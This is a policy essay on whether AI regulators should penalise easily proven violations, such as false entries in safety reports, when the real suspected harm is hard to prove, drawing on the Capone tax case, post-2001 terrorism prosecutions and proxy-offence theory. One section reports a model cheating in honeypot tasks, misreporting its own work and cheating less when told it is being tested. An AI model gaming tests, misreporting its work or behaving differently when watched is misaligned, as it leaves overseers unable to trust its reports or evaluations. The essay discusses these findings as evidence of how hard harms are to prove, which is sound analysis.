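# Enforcing AI safety through easily proven violations when the main harm is hard to prove

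## Proxy violations, core harms and the problem of proof

Regulators and prosecutors sometimes punish a breach they can prove because they suspect a worse wrong they cannot. The practice is centuries old in criminal law, and the agencies that now oversee artificial intelligence have their own reasons to use it. Suppose an agency suspects that a developer has released a model that helps people break into computer networks. The agency cannot prove it, because the model refuses when the agency's testers ask for such help, and nobody can trace an actual break-in to the model. But an inspector finds that the developer's safety report includes results for a test the company never ran, which the agency can prove in an afternoon using the company's logs. The agency must decide whether to bring the case it can win, and how heavy a penalty to seek, when its real worry is the model.

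The help with break-ins is the core harm, the dangerous conduct or injury that enforcement exists to prevent. The false entry is a proxy violation, an easily proven breach that an authority punishes because it thinks the breach accompanies a core harm. A missing record or an unreported training run could also be a proxy violation. Such breaches are legible, meaning that an investigator can establish them from documents, logs or measurements without disputed expert judgement. By contrast, qualified experts may well disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

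A proxy offence forbids conduct that is harmless, or nearly so, in order to reach a core harm. In *Proxy Crimes*, Bystranowski and Mungan (2022) sort these offences by how the forbidden conduct relates to the wrong behind it. Some apply before the wrong, such as laws against carrying burglary tools. Others apply afterwards. Jeremy Bentham, who called these "presumed offences", gave the example of an English law against rubbing out the marks on shipwrecked goods, which hardly anyone but a thief would do. A third kind removes the element of the original offence that is hardest to prove. Under a ban on officials accepting gratuities, for example, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove the corrupt bargain that turns a gift into a bribe. AI rules could take any of these forms. A legislature might require notice before a very large training run, forbid deleting logs after an incident, or penalise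 releasing a model without a set test, whether or not the release was careless.

In pretextual enforcement, an enforcer chooses a target on suspicion of one wrong and uses existing rules to charge it with a lesser one. Richman and Stuntz (2005) named their essay *Al Capone's Revenge* after the gangster whom federal prosecutors convicted of tax evasion. They observe that American courts almost always allow pretextual enforcement. The government argues that people who commit large crimes should not gain immunity for their small ones.

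A legislature's decision to write a proxy offence is separate from an enforcer's decision to act on a pretext, and either can happen without the other. A camera that catches every speeding driver enforces something close to a proxy offence, because some of those drivers endangered nobody, but there is no pretext, because nobody picked the drivers out. Tax evasion is wrong in itself, but a prosecutor can still use it as a pretext. The objections also differ. A legislature debates its rule in public and applies it to everyone, so critics can see from the statute whether it reaches too far and ask for an amendment. An enforcer chooses one target, for reasons it may never state, and the remedy is to change how the agency selects and explains its cases. The invented example involves no proxy offence, because lying to a safety regulator is wrong on almost any view, but the agency's motive and the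 size of the fine are open to question.

Many duties in AI law are only partly proxies, because they also protect people directly. If a developer must report serious incidents, each report lets the regulator warn other companies, which can then look for the same fault. A missing report does damage even if the developer's model turns out to be safe. A duty to obtain training text legally may have no such safety value. A pirated copy of a novel contains the same words as a purchased copy, so a model trained on either will behave the same way. The piracy may wrong the author, but an investigator can learn little from it about whether the model is dangerous. When a duty itself protects people, an enforcer has less need to rely on an unproven suspicion to justify the penalty.

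### What a case about the core harm must establish

To punish the core harm directly, the agency in the example would have to show that the model gives the forbidden help (behaviour), that this help led to an injury (causation), and that the developer knew or should have known of the danger (fault). To prove carelessness, it would also have to show what reasonable care would have required. Serious criminal charges usually require more than carelessness, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

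A criminal court can convict only if each element of the offense is proved beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally decline to express this standard as a probability, though lawyers often put it at 90 or 95 percent. A civil court asks only whether each element is more likely than not, a standard that American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, which many states apply to fraud. Regulatory fines in the United States are mostly civil penalties, so an agency that seeks one normally has to meet only the preponderance standard.

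A proxy changes what the enforcer has to prove but not the standard of proof. The philosopher of law Michael Moore regards this as an evasion, and Bystranowski and Mungan set out his argument as a dilemma. If the proxy conduct makes the core wrong practically certain, the prosecutor could charge the core wrong and does not need the proxy. If it does not, the prosecutor is obtaining punishment on evidence that would have failed if offered as proof of the core wrong.

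Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of developers that falsify test entries also release dangerous models. Proving that a developer falsified entries would then establish a 70 percent probability that it also released a dangerous model. On the arithmetic alone, that meets the civil standard of proof but falls far short of the criminal one. Moore's objection is therefore weaker against fines than against prison sentences. It still has some force against fines because nobody has measured the true figure for AI developers, and it could as easily be 10 percent.

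Bentham, who disliked presumed offences for a different reason, thought that courts should accept the suspicious conduct as proof of the principal crime. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, traces the dispute to rival theories of punishment. Retributivists, who would punish people only as they deserve, have strong reasons to keep the threshold of proof high, while consequentialists, who judge punishment by its effects, may want to lower it in some cases. Much of the disagreement disappears if the penalty is set for the proxy violation alone. An agency can fine a company what any other would pay for a false entry without inferring anything about the model. It needs that inference only for any penalty it adds because of its suspicion.

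### Why harms from AI resist proof

Behaviour is hard to establish because a language model's output varies from run to run, even on the same task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, in "honeypot" environments, which are tasks built to contain an easy way of cheating. The model cheated in about 0 percent of runs on almost every task, but in 34 percent of runs on one of the few tasks where it did cheat. Two inspectors who chose different tasks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

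Reading the transcripts was not enough to settle the question either. At first peralice thought the automated grader had flagged the runs by mistake, because the model's description of its own work looked honest. Comparing that description with the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used, in ways that changed what the solution did. Peralice spent a few days on this work and calls it very tentative. A court could consider a failure rate, as courts do with defective products, but the parties here would first have to agree on which tasks to count and what a failure is.

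A further difficulty is that models can recognise tests. When peralice added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The ability to recognise tests is widespread. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 89 percent of the time.

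Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition, and the evidence on action is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted-access counterpart of Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

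In court, it would matter a great deal whether a model behaves better or worse under test. If it behaves better, a clean result does not clear the developer. But Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, and a developer could use that possibility to dismiss an alarming result. Some evaluators already doubt their own tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being in a test that the results were unreliable.

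Much of the evidence about causation and fault sits with the developer, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which gave it unusually deep access to internal data and staff. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still cannot check the conclusions against the redacted evidence.

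A regulator with the power to compel documents would be better placed than METR, which saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for allowing the investigation and urged Congress to subpoena the rest. Even small differences in wording between public and private accounts can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up of its research at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. It is far from obvious that the public sentence was false, so even a company's written statements can be hard to judge.

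Full access would not settle what reasonable care required. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. If specialists with access to the private report cannot be certain whether a company crossed its own threshold, a judge will find it hard to rule that a careful company would have stopped there.

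Finally, the worst harms have not happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating is a forecast, so there is no injury whose cause a court could trace. The law does punish people for creating risks, as with reckless driving, but the prosecutor must then prove the size of the risk, which raises the same difficulties about behaviour and expert judgement.

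A mistake in a report is much simpler to prove. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains a minor real counterpart to the invented example. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and found that the company's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. Anyone with the responses can check that by counting. METR also judged the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Nothing suggests that the miscount was deliberate, and a regulator who had read it as a sign of hidden danger would have been wrong.

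### Deterrence, legitimacy cost and distortion

Three tests help to decide when it is wise to punish the violation that can be proven. One is which wrongdoing the penalty deters. A fine for a false entry should discourage false entries, but it discourages dangerous releases only if developers understand that danger prompted the inspection. Richman and Stuntz argue that pretextual charges obscure this signal, since would-be offenders may learn to avoid the lesser charge and underestimate the penalty for the greater one. Bystranowski and Mungan are more hopeful about proxy offences, which in their analysis raise the expected penalty for the core wrong but also deter some innocent conduct.

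An enforcer loses trust when its charges do not match its reasons for bringing them. Richman and Stuntz consider this more important than unfairness to the defendant, which had dominated the earlier debate. Voters and legislators judge prosecutors partly by the cases they bring, and when a charge has little to do with the suspicion behind it, outsiders cannot tell whether prosecutors are doing their job. An agency could try to avoid this problem by announcing its suspicion along with the charge, but it would then be publicly accusing the company of something the company could not answer at trial.

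Distortion is a change in behaviour that satisfies the proxy rule without reducing the core harm, or that makes the harm worse. After a heavy fine for a false entry, a developer might check its reports more carefully. It might also run fewer tests and describe them more vaguely, so that inspectors find fewer errors. Penalties could also discourage voluntary access. Anthropic let METR see internal data that outsiders could not otherwise have examined, and a company that expects a penalty for each discrepancy an outside reviewer finds has good reason to stop inviting reviewers.

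## Al Capone's tax conviction and the terrorism prosecutions after 2001

In 1931 Al Capone was the leading gangster in Chicago. He ran illegal breweries during Prohibition, bribed much of the city's government and murdered competitors. Much of the country knew this, but prosecutors could not easily prove it, so the federal government charged him with failing to pay income tax. In 1927 the Supreme Court had rejected a bootlegger's argument that his right not to incriminate himself excused him from filing a tax return, and in 1929 prosecutors had won a tax case against Capone's brother Ralph. Capone reportedly called the charge against him "a lot of bunk" and said the government could not collect legal taxes from illegal money. A jury convicted him, and he went to a federal penitentiary.

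Richman and Stuntz identify four features of Capone's case. Investigators found a lesser crime while looking into greater ones. The government must punish that kind of crime occasionally but cannot punish it every time. The crime was easier to prove than bootlegging or murder, and the target was famous. They find the same features in two later cases. Investigators who suspected the businesswoman Martha Stewart of insider trading caught her lying to them, and a jury convicted her of making false statements and obstructing justice. Kenneth Starr, an independent counsel, first investigated President Bill Clinton's part in Whitewater, a failed Arkansas property venture, then pursued him for lying under oath about an affair. The House impeached Clinton, and the Senate acquitted him.

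### The conventional defence

Richman and Stuntz set out the usual defence of such cases and accept much of it. Tax evasion and perjury do real damage, and more people would cheat and lie if nobody went to prison for it. But the government lacks the resources to prosecute every taxpayer who hides income or every witness who distorts the truth in a civil suit, so it has to choose. If it picked people at random, most investigations would find nothing. Charging the offences that investigators come across while looking for something worse takes far less effort.

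Selecting people by suspicion also makes it less likely that the government will punish someone wholly innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 5 percent chance that Capone was innocent of the tax charge and a 20 percent chance that he was innocent of everything else. If the two are independent, the chance that he was innocent of both was 1 percent. They may not be independent, though, because investigators who are sure that a man is a murderer may also interpret his financial records uncharitably. The calculation also doesn't justify a longer sentence for the tax crime, because there would still be a 20 percent chance that he had done nothing worse.

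Critics object most to the choice of famous targets. The legal scholar Robert Gordon would accept a random audit of perjury in civil cases, but thinks that prosecuting a public figure for something usually ignored makes the defendant look like a martyr. Monroe Freedman, writing in 1967 about Attorney General Robert Kennedy's efforts to "get" the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, wrote that a determined prosecutor could find something to charge almost anyone with. Richman and Stuntz answer that if the government can bring only a few cases, it will deter more people by choosing well-publicized ones. They add that letting Capone off like an ordinary tax cheat would have led the public to think that rich gangsters were above the law.

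The defence ultimately relies on juries, which can refuse to convict when a prosecutor makes too much of a small offence. Another independent counsel, Donald Smaltz, prosecuted the former agriculture secretary Mike Espy over gifts that included Super Bowl tickets, and the jury acquitted Espy on every count. Starr's reputation suffered, and about two-thirds of Americans told Gallup in 1999 that they had a negative opinion of him. But a jury can restrain a prosecutor only if there is a trial. Richman and Stuntz concede that a defendant facing twenty years for fraud might well plead guilty to a trivial perjury charge in exchange for a short sentence. They blame this on harsh sentencing and the ease of adding charges, which also affect cases that involve no pretext. A company that expects a long dispute with its regulator has a similar reason to settle, so juries would probably do little to restrain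 an AI safety agency.

On this view, the way to prevent unfairness is to define crimes narrowly and set sensible penalties, after which the prosecutor's motives hardly matter. Dorf on Law's *When Pretexts Make Sense* (2009) takes a similar position, accepting that pretexts are sometimes necessary but condemning those that target relatively insignificant conduct, such as steroid use, that may not deserve prosecution. Under this rule, a developer prosecuted for filing an accurate report on the wrong form would have grounds for complaint, but one prosecuted for inventing test results would not. Few legal scholars had examined pretextual prosecution at length before 2005. Richman and Stuntz name *Pretextual Prosecution* (2004), by the former Justice Department official Harry Litman, as an exception.

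### What the courts allow

The leading case behind the courts' tolerance of pretextual enforcement is *Wayte v. United States* (1985). Like about 674,000 other young men, David Wayte refused to register for the draft, but he also wrote to the government to say so. Prosecutors at first charged only men who reported themselves or whom others reported, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wayte v. United States* calls a passive enforcement policy. Wayte argued that the government was punishing him for his letters. The Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2, and the Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted its view that such men had effectively "selected themselves" for prosecution. Richman and Stuntz describe the case as almost a pretext case.

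In *Selective and vindictive prosecution* (2025), Rory Little explains why defendants who claim selective prosecution almost always lose. A defendant must show that the government did not prosecute other people in a similar position, and that it chose the defendant for an improper reason such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. The evidence is usually in the prosecutor's files, but a court will not order the prosecutor to hand it over until the defendant has made a credible showing of discrimination. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the defendants pointed out that all 24 people prosecuted for cocaine offences in one district were Black, and the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to obtain the files. Little cites a 2009 article by Stephanos Bibas, which found that the last successful claim of racially selective prosecution appeared to date from 1886.

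Little wrote soon after federal prosecutors indicted James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York. President Trump had urged his attorney general in public posts to charge them both. Comey and James denied the charges, and Trump said the matter was about justice, not revenge. Little thinks Trump's posts may provide the evidence of motive that other defendants cannot obtain. Politicians of both parties have accused prosecutors of bad faith, and *Bad Faith Prosecution* (Woolhandler, Nash and Collins, 2023) describes such accusations as more common than ever.

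Two state cases show how trivial a charge can be before a court rejects it. In *People v. Mantel* (1976), the owners of a Times Square sex shop argued that New York enforced its building code only against businesses like theirs, and the court dismissed the argument with contempt. In *People v. Kail* (1986), police in Champaign, Illinois, had orders to arrest suspected prostitutes for any offence they could find. They arrested one woman for riding a bicycle without a bell, searched her and found drugs. The court overturned her drug conviction. Richman and Stuntz think the two results together are close to ideal if the only concern is unfairness to defendants, but they add that courts rarely follow *Kail*.

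An AI developer would therefore probably lose in an American court if it argued that a regulator had fined it over a missing record because of an unproven suspicion about its model, since suspicion of danger is a legitimate reason to look closely at a company. A developer that had publicly criticised the government shortly before the fine would have a better argument, but would need unusually good evidence of the regulator's motive. Most of the restraint on pretextual enforcement has to come from the agency or the legislature.

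### Charges as signals

Richman and Stuntz disagree with the conventional defence about what outsiders learn from a conviction. After years of investigation, the public still did not know whether Clinton had committed fraud in the Whitewater affair. Voters also could not tell whether Starr had pursued the perjury because the fraud was real but hard to prove, or because a sex scandal would make headlines. Starr's successor eventually reported that the evidence was insufficient to prove a crime. A prosecutor who wins a lesser conviction gets the credit immediately, while the whole office loses trust over many years, so individual prosecutors have little reason to stop bringing such cases.

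The loss is small when the public has other sources of information. Newspapers had reported Capone's business in detail, and the killings were public knowledge. Richman and Stuntz think the same was true in the 1960s, when Robert Kennedy's Justice Department charged a former Capone gunman under the Migratory Bird Act for having 563 game birds in his freezer, 539 over the limit. The public already knew that the Mafia existed. But when an agency suspects that a model is dangerous, much of what outsiders know about the model comes from the developer, and they learn almost nothing more from a fine for a missing record.

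Richman and Stuntz write that gangsters learned from the Capone case to stay out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay their taxes. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many bootleggers drew that lesson, and a gangster might equally have concluded that the government would find some way to convict him. Their evidence about tax enforcement is better. For decades after Capone's conviction, prosecutors brought tax cases against mobsters, drug dealers and corrupt officials. A 1999 review by the former FBI director William Webster faulted the tax agency's criminal investigators for concentrating on illegal income at the expense of ordinary tax compliance. Richman and Stuntz conclude that ordinary tax cheats knew they were getting little attention and had less to fear.

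An AI regulator could suffer a similar loss if it enforced its reporting rules only against developers it already suspected. Other developers would learn that they could neglect their reports, and the regulator would lose the warnings those reports should provide. It could limit the damage by checking some reports at random, which takes much less work than investigating taxpayers at random when there are only a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

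Richman and Stuntz would also make the lesser charges harder to bring. Their main example is *Brogan v. United States* (1998). Two federal investigators visited James Brogan, a union officer, at home without warning. They already had records showing that he had taken cash from an employer. They asked whether he had received any money, and he said no. The investigators then told him that they had the records and that lying to them was a crime. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for the false statement, although Justice Ginsburg observed that his denial had apparently misled no one. A regulator could manufacture an offence in the same way, by asking a developer a question it could already answer. A false entry in a safety report is a sounder basis for a charge, because the regulator and the public may rely on the report.

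Sentencing rules can make pretextual charging more tempting. Federal guidelines let judges consider a defendant's other criminal conduct as well as the crime of conviction. Richman and Stuntz call this a kind of subsidy for pretextual charging, since a prosecutor can prove a small offence and have the judge punish a large one. A statute that let an agency multiply a paperwork fine because it suspected a model was dangerous would encourage pretextual charging in the same way.

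### Why federal prosecutors do it more

Local district attorneys rarely bring cases like Capone's, which Richman and Stuntz attribute to what voters can see. A district attorney must deal with murder, robbery and burglary or lose the next election. These crimes take up nearly all of the office's time. Between 1974 and 1990, felony prosecutions more than doubled, while the number of local prosecutors rose from 17,000 to 20,000. The FBI also publishes counts of serious crimes, so if a city had three times as many murders as murder prosecutions, a rival candidate would point it out. Replying that many of the killers were in prison for other crimes would not help much. Finally, people know roughly what murder is, so a state legislature cannot stretch the definition to make convictions easier.

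Federal prosecutors have wide powers, but voters expect them to control only a few kinds of crime. Nobody can count frauds the way police count murders. When American savings banks collapsed in the late 1980s, for example, nobody could say how much of the damage was criminal. Congress has also written offences that make convictions easier. A prosecutor can convict a local official of mail fraud for secretly taking money without proving what the official gave in return. Richman and Stuntz compare the federal criminal code to a menu from which prosecutors choose after deciding whom to send to prison.

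The statistics fit this account only loosely. Guilty pleas made up 58 percent of state murder convictions, compared with 95 percent of all state felony convictions, and 5 percent of murder defendants went to trial and won, compared with 1 percent of all felony defendants. Richman and Stuntz infer that district attorneys would rather charge murder and risk losing than win on something unrelated. But murder sentences are so long that defendants also have less to lose by going to trial. Pleas made up 96 percent of federal felony convictions, almost the same as the state share. State prosecutors also apply some laws unevenly. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) points to extensive evidence that prosecutors vigorously enforce many statutes in some situations and systematically ignore them in others. This is compatible with the essay's claim, which covers only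 violent felonies and major thefts, but it makes local prosecutors a weaker model than they first appear.

An AI safety agency would resemble a federal prosecutor's office more than a local one. It would have many rules and few staff, and outsiders would have no count of dangerous models to compare with its cases. If Richman and Stuntz are right, the agency will drift towards pretextual enforcement even if its staff mean well.

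### Counting terrorists after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, voters suddenly cared a great deal about terrorism, a core harm that federal prosecutors were responsible for fighting. The Justice Department announced that it would use every available charge against suspected terrorists, and Attorney General John Ashcroft cited Kennedy's treatment of the Mafia as a precedent. Ashcroft listed 212 charges, some of them for document fraud. When a congressman asked in March 2003 whether the charges were really related to terrorism, Ashcroft answered that they concerned "individuals that we believe are related to terrorism".

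The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had already checked the figures. As Richman and Stuntz report, it found that the Department had misclassified at least 132 of the 288 convictions it counted as terrorism-related in fiscal year 2002, and that the accuracy of the other 156 was questionable. CBS News, in *GAO: U.S. Inflated Terror Successes*, added that prosecutors moved all but five of the 132 into a category called "anti-terrorism", which covers cases meant to prevent or disrupt threats. Of 174 convictions originally labelled international terrorism, the auditors could verify only 43. Most of the errors were therefore about the type of terrorism case, but Congress needed that information to judge the Department's budget requests.

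*Criminal Terrorism Enforcement Since the 9/11/01 Attacks* (2003), by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group at Syracuse University, tracks what happened to people whom investigators referred to prosecutors in the two years after the attacks. By September 2003 the government had convicted 879 of them in terrorism and anti-terrorism cases, and 373 of those convicted received prison sentences. The median sentence for international terrorism was 14 days. Convictions in that category rose from 24 in the two years before the attacks to 184 in the two years after, but the number of people sentenced to five years or more fell from six to three.

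TRAC warned that serious cases take longer and that many were still pending. Its later count showed that the serious cases had been slower. By May 2006, the same group of referrals had produced 1,329 convictions and 625 prison sentences (TRAC, 2006). Fourteen people had received 20 years or more, up from five in 2003. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation critical of the government's policy, had counted 23 sentences of five years or more in the 2003 figures, and by 2006 there were 67. But more than three-quarters of the people convicted had received no further prison time or less than a year.

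Short prison sentences do not prove that prosecutors had the wrong people. Even when the strategy works as intended, a real plotter convicted of visa fraud gets a visa fraud sentence, just as a harmless person would. A successful campaign against hidden terrorists could therefore produce almost the same statistics as an indiscriminate round-up of people with false papers, and neither Congress nor the public could tell which they were paying for.

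The Department of Justice replied to TRAC before the study's official release date. In its *Statement of Mark Corallo, Director of Public Affairs, Regarding TRAC Study* (2003), Corallo cited Capone and said that the government might charge potential terrorists with lesser offences to get them off the streets early. He also argued that people who plead guilty to lesser charges often provide valuable information, and gave the example of six men from the Buffalo area who had trained in al-Qaeda camps and were cooperating with investigators. The example is awkward because those men had pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda, which is what they were suspected of doing.

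The statement's other example was 49 workers at Charlotte airport who were convicted of identity document fraud and then deported. The Department said that the convictions served airport security, but it did not say that any of the workers was a terrorist. The convictions may have helped security, since false papers make it harder to know who has access to an aircraft. But that is a reason to enforce the identity rules for their own sake, against anyone who breaks them.

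The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General later objected to counting such cases. Its report *The Department of Justice's Internal Controls Over Terrorism Reporting* (2007) found that 24 of the 26 terrorism statistics it tested were inaccurate. The Criminal Division had mostly reported too few cases, but the FBI had overstated its terrorism-related convictions because it labelled cases as terrorism when it opened them and did not change the label when no link to terrorism emerged. The office that supports federal prosecutors argued that an "anti-terrorism" case needed no link to a terrorist if its purpose was prevention. The inspector general replied that almost any federal case could qualify under this definition, and that the Department could report the results of an airport operation without implying that everyone arrested was connected to terrorism.

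The number of defendants whom federal prosecutors charged in international terrorism cases fell from 355 in 2002 to 46 in 2005, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Terror prosecutions return to pre-Sept. 11 levels*. In its budget request for 2009, the Department of Justice told Congress that it had won 319 convictions or guilty pleas in terrorism or terrorism-related cases, and that no foreign national had carried out a terrorist attack on American soil from 2003 through 2007. The prosecutions could explain the absence of attacks, but so could a lack of plotters to begin with. TRAC pointed out in 2003 that nobody can count the events that enforcement prevents.

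### When the harm must be stopped in advance

Even so, Richman and Stuntz do not want the Justice Department to give up the practice in terrorism cases, where there may be "no realistic alternative". Members of an al-Qaeda cell may not openly break any law until they are ready to attack, and prosecutors can seldom prove a plan before the attack. They proved a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks in time only because an FBI informant had joined the group. A minor charge can get a suspect into custody, put pressure on him to cooperate, and let the government avoid revealing its intelligence sources at trial. Officials in Washington also supervise terrorism cases closely, which makes it harder for an ambitious local prosecutor to abuse the method.

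Some of this reasoning applies to catastrophic risk from AI. A regulator that waited for proof of a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it, and the evidence beforehand is likely to be ambiguous, as it is with a terrorist plot. The regulator may also want to avoid a public trial about what a model can do if the details would help someone misuse it.

But the concession depends on there being no alternative, and a regulator usually has more options with a known company than the police have with a hidden cell. A frontier developer has offices, staff and computer logs. A legislature can require it to test its models, keep records and admit inspectors. It can also empower an agency to delay a release on evidence of serious risk, without proof that anyone has committed an offence. Experts would still disagree about the evidence, but they would be arguing openly about the main harm. The comparison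 with terrorism fits better if a developer hides a training run, because the failure to report it might then be the only thing the regulator could prove in time.

The penalties also work differently. Prison or deportation physically removes a suspected terrorist whatever the charge, but a fine for a missing record doesn't stop a company from using a dangerous model, and a rich company may simply pay it. To prevent a catastrophe, the regulator would need the proxy violation to lead to something more, such as an inspection or a temporary halt. Richman and Stuntz describe a precedent, which they call Capone in reverse, from the New York subway. When police began arresting people for jumping the turnstiles, about one in seven of those arrested was wanted on a warrant for another offence, so the small charge led to a prosecution for the larger crime instead of replacing it. An AI regulator could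 similarly treat a false test result as grounds for examining the model, and drop its suspicion if the model turned out to be safe.

A terrorist intends the harm and has to hide the preparations, so false papers are at least weak evidence of terrorism, though most people who use them are not terrorists. An AI developer could cause a catastrophe by honest mistake while filling in every form correctly, and enforcing record-keeping rules would not catch that mistake. Suspicion-based charges are most useful against developers that conceal what they know, and an agency that relied heavily on such charges might neglect developers that are honestly mistaken.

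A regulator that uses such charges can at least count them honestly. In 2010 the Justice Department released a list of 403 people convicted in cases connected with international terrorism, with their names, charges and sentences. JURIST's *DOJ releases details on 400 convicted of terrorism-related offenses since 9/11* (2010) reports that the list had a separate category for 159 people convicted of crimes directly related to international terrorism. An AI agency could publish its penalties for unsafe models separately from those for bad records, and leave unproven suspicions out of both totals.

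## Burglary tools and cash reports: when punishing a proxy does more good than harm

Prosecutors convicted Capone under a law that Congress wrote to collect taxes. When a legislature writes a proxy offence instead, the law also covers people whom nobody suspects of the main harm. Its merits therefore depend less on a prosecutor's motives than on how much harm it prevents and how many innocent people it affects. Bystranowski and Mungan offer a way to compare these two effects.

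### Tools, cash and gifts

In 1956 a federal appeals court in Washington overturned the conviction of a man named Benton. Police had acted on an informer's hint and searched his car, where they found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw, a knotted rope and a hand drill. The law made it a crime to possess any tool that "reasonably may be employed in the commission of any crime" unless the owner could account for it satisfactorily. Judge Bazelon reasoned that such tools have many honest uses, so owning them is poor evidence of criminal intent. He thought a legislature could presume guilt from possession of things that people generally hold for illicit purposes, such as opium and lottery tickets.

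Laws against burglary tools apply before any burglary takes place, and it is hard to decide how broadly to write them. If a law covers anything useful to a burglar, police can stop many burglaries but can also arrest carpenters. Limiting it to things that only a burglar would carry protects carpenters, but lets burglars switch to screwdrivers. A threshold based on training compute would raise the same problem, as would a law against holding large collections of malicious code, which security researchers need.

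Cash reporting rules usually apply after the main wrong has been committed. American law requires anyone who carries more than $10,000 across the border to declare it. Carrying the money is legal, but criminals have more reason than most travellers to move large sums quietly, often to a country where laundering is easier. Bystranowski and Mungan put missing asset disclosures and neglected environmental records in the same group. An official who has taken bribes is more likely than an honest one to leave assets off a declaration, and a company that has dumped pollutants illegally is more likely than others to neglect its records. Most AI reporting duties also belong in this group, because a developer whose safety tests went badly has more reason to leave out the results.

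The ban on illegal gratuities drops the element of bribery that is hardest to prove, the corrupt bargain, which people usually make in private without leaving a record. An AI law would do something similar if it fined a developer whenever its model gave out instructions for a forbidden weapon, whether or not the developer had been careless.

These offences also differ in how easily a criminal can obey the proxy rule and still commit the crime. A burglar can leave the crowbar at home and break a window, and a drug dealer can keep the cash in the country. An official cannot take a bribe without taking something of value, so every bribe-taker also breaks the gift rule. If accurate records would reveal the dumping, a polluter must falsify them to hide it. Otherwise, the polluter can keep accurate records and go on dumping.

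### Three ways to reduce the harm

Bystranowski and Mungan describe three ways a proxy offence can reduce the core harm. One is by lowering the profit from crime. A dealer who has to declare cash must either find a more expensive way to move it or risk a penalty. This can discourage some people from dealing even if the police catch no more dealers than before.

A proxy offence can also let authorities intervene earlier. Police who find a crowbar on someone planning a burglary can arrest them before the break-in, even if the threat of punishment did not deter them. Finally, a proxy offence can make proof easier, as the gratuities law does, so that offenders expect punishment more often.

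One offence can work through all three channels. A law against burglary tools makes burglary less convenient, gives police grounds for an early arrest, and lets a prosecutor convict a suspected burglar who can't be linked to a particular break-in. For AI, much depends on when the developer must comply. If a developer must report test results before it releases a model, inspectors who notice a missing report can examine the model while it is still inside the company. If the report is due three months after release, its absence can still make a later case easier to prove, but inspectors will notice it too late to prevent any harm the model has already done.

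### The costs and benefits

Bystranowski and Mungan combine these effects in a formula for what society gains or loses by punishing the proxy conduct with a sanction of severity s:

Net benefit = γ[H(0) − (1−p)H(s)] − (1−γ)B(s) − (σs+k)[γc(s) + (1−γ)b(s)]

The first part is the reduction in harm. A share γ (gamma) of people are potential offenders. H(0) is the average harm each of them would do without the proxy offence, and H(s) is the average harm each would attempt with it in place. Enforcers step in early and prevent a share p of that attempted harm. The reduction is the sum of deterrence, γ[H(0) − H(s)], and early prevention, γpH(s).

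The next part is the loss to everyone else, who make up a share 1−γ of the population. B(s) is the average value of the innocent conduct they give up for fear of punishment, such as the convenience to a carpenter of keeping tools in the car.

The last part is the cost of punishment. Each case has a fixed cost k, which includes searches and time in court, and a cost σs (sigma times s) that rises with the severity s of the sanction. The enforcer punishes a share c(s) of the potential offenders and a share b(s) of the innocent. Punishing a guilty person counts as a cost, as is usual in the economics of crime.

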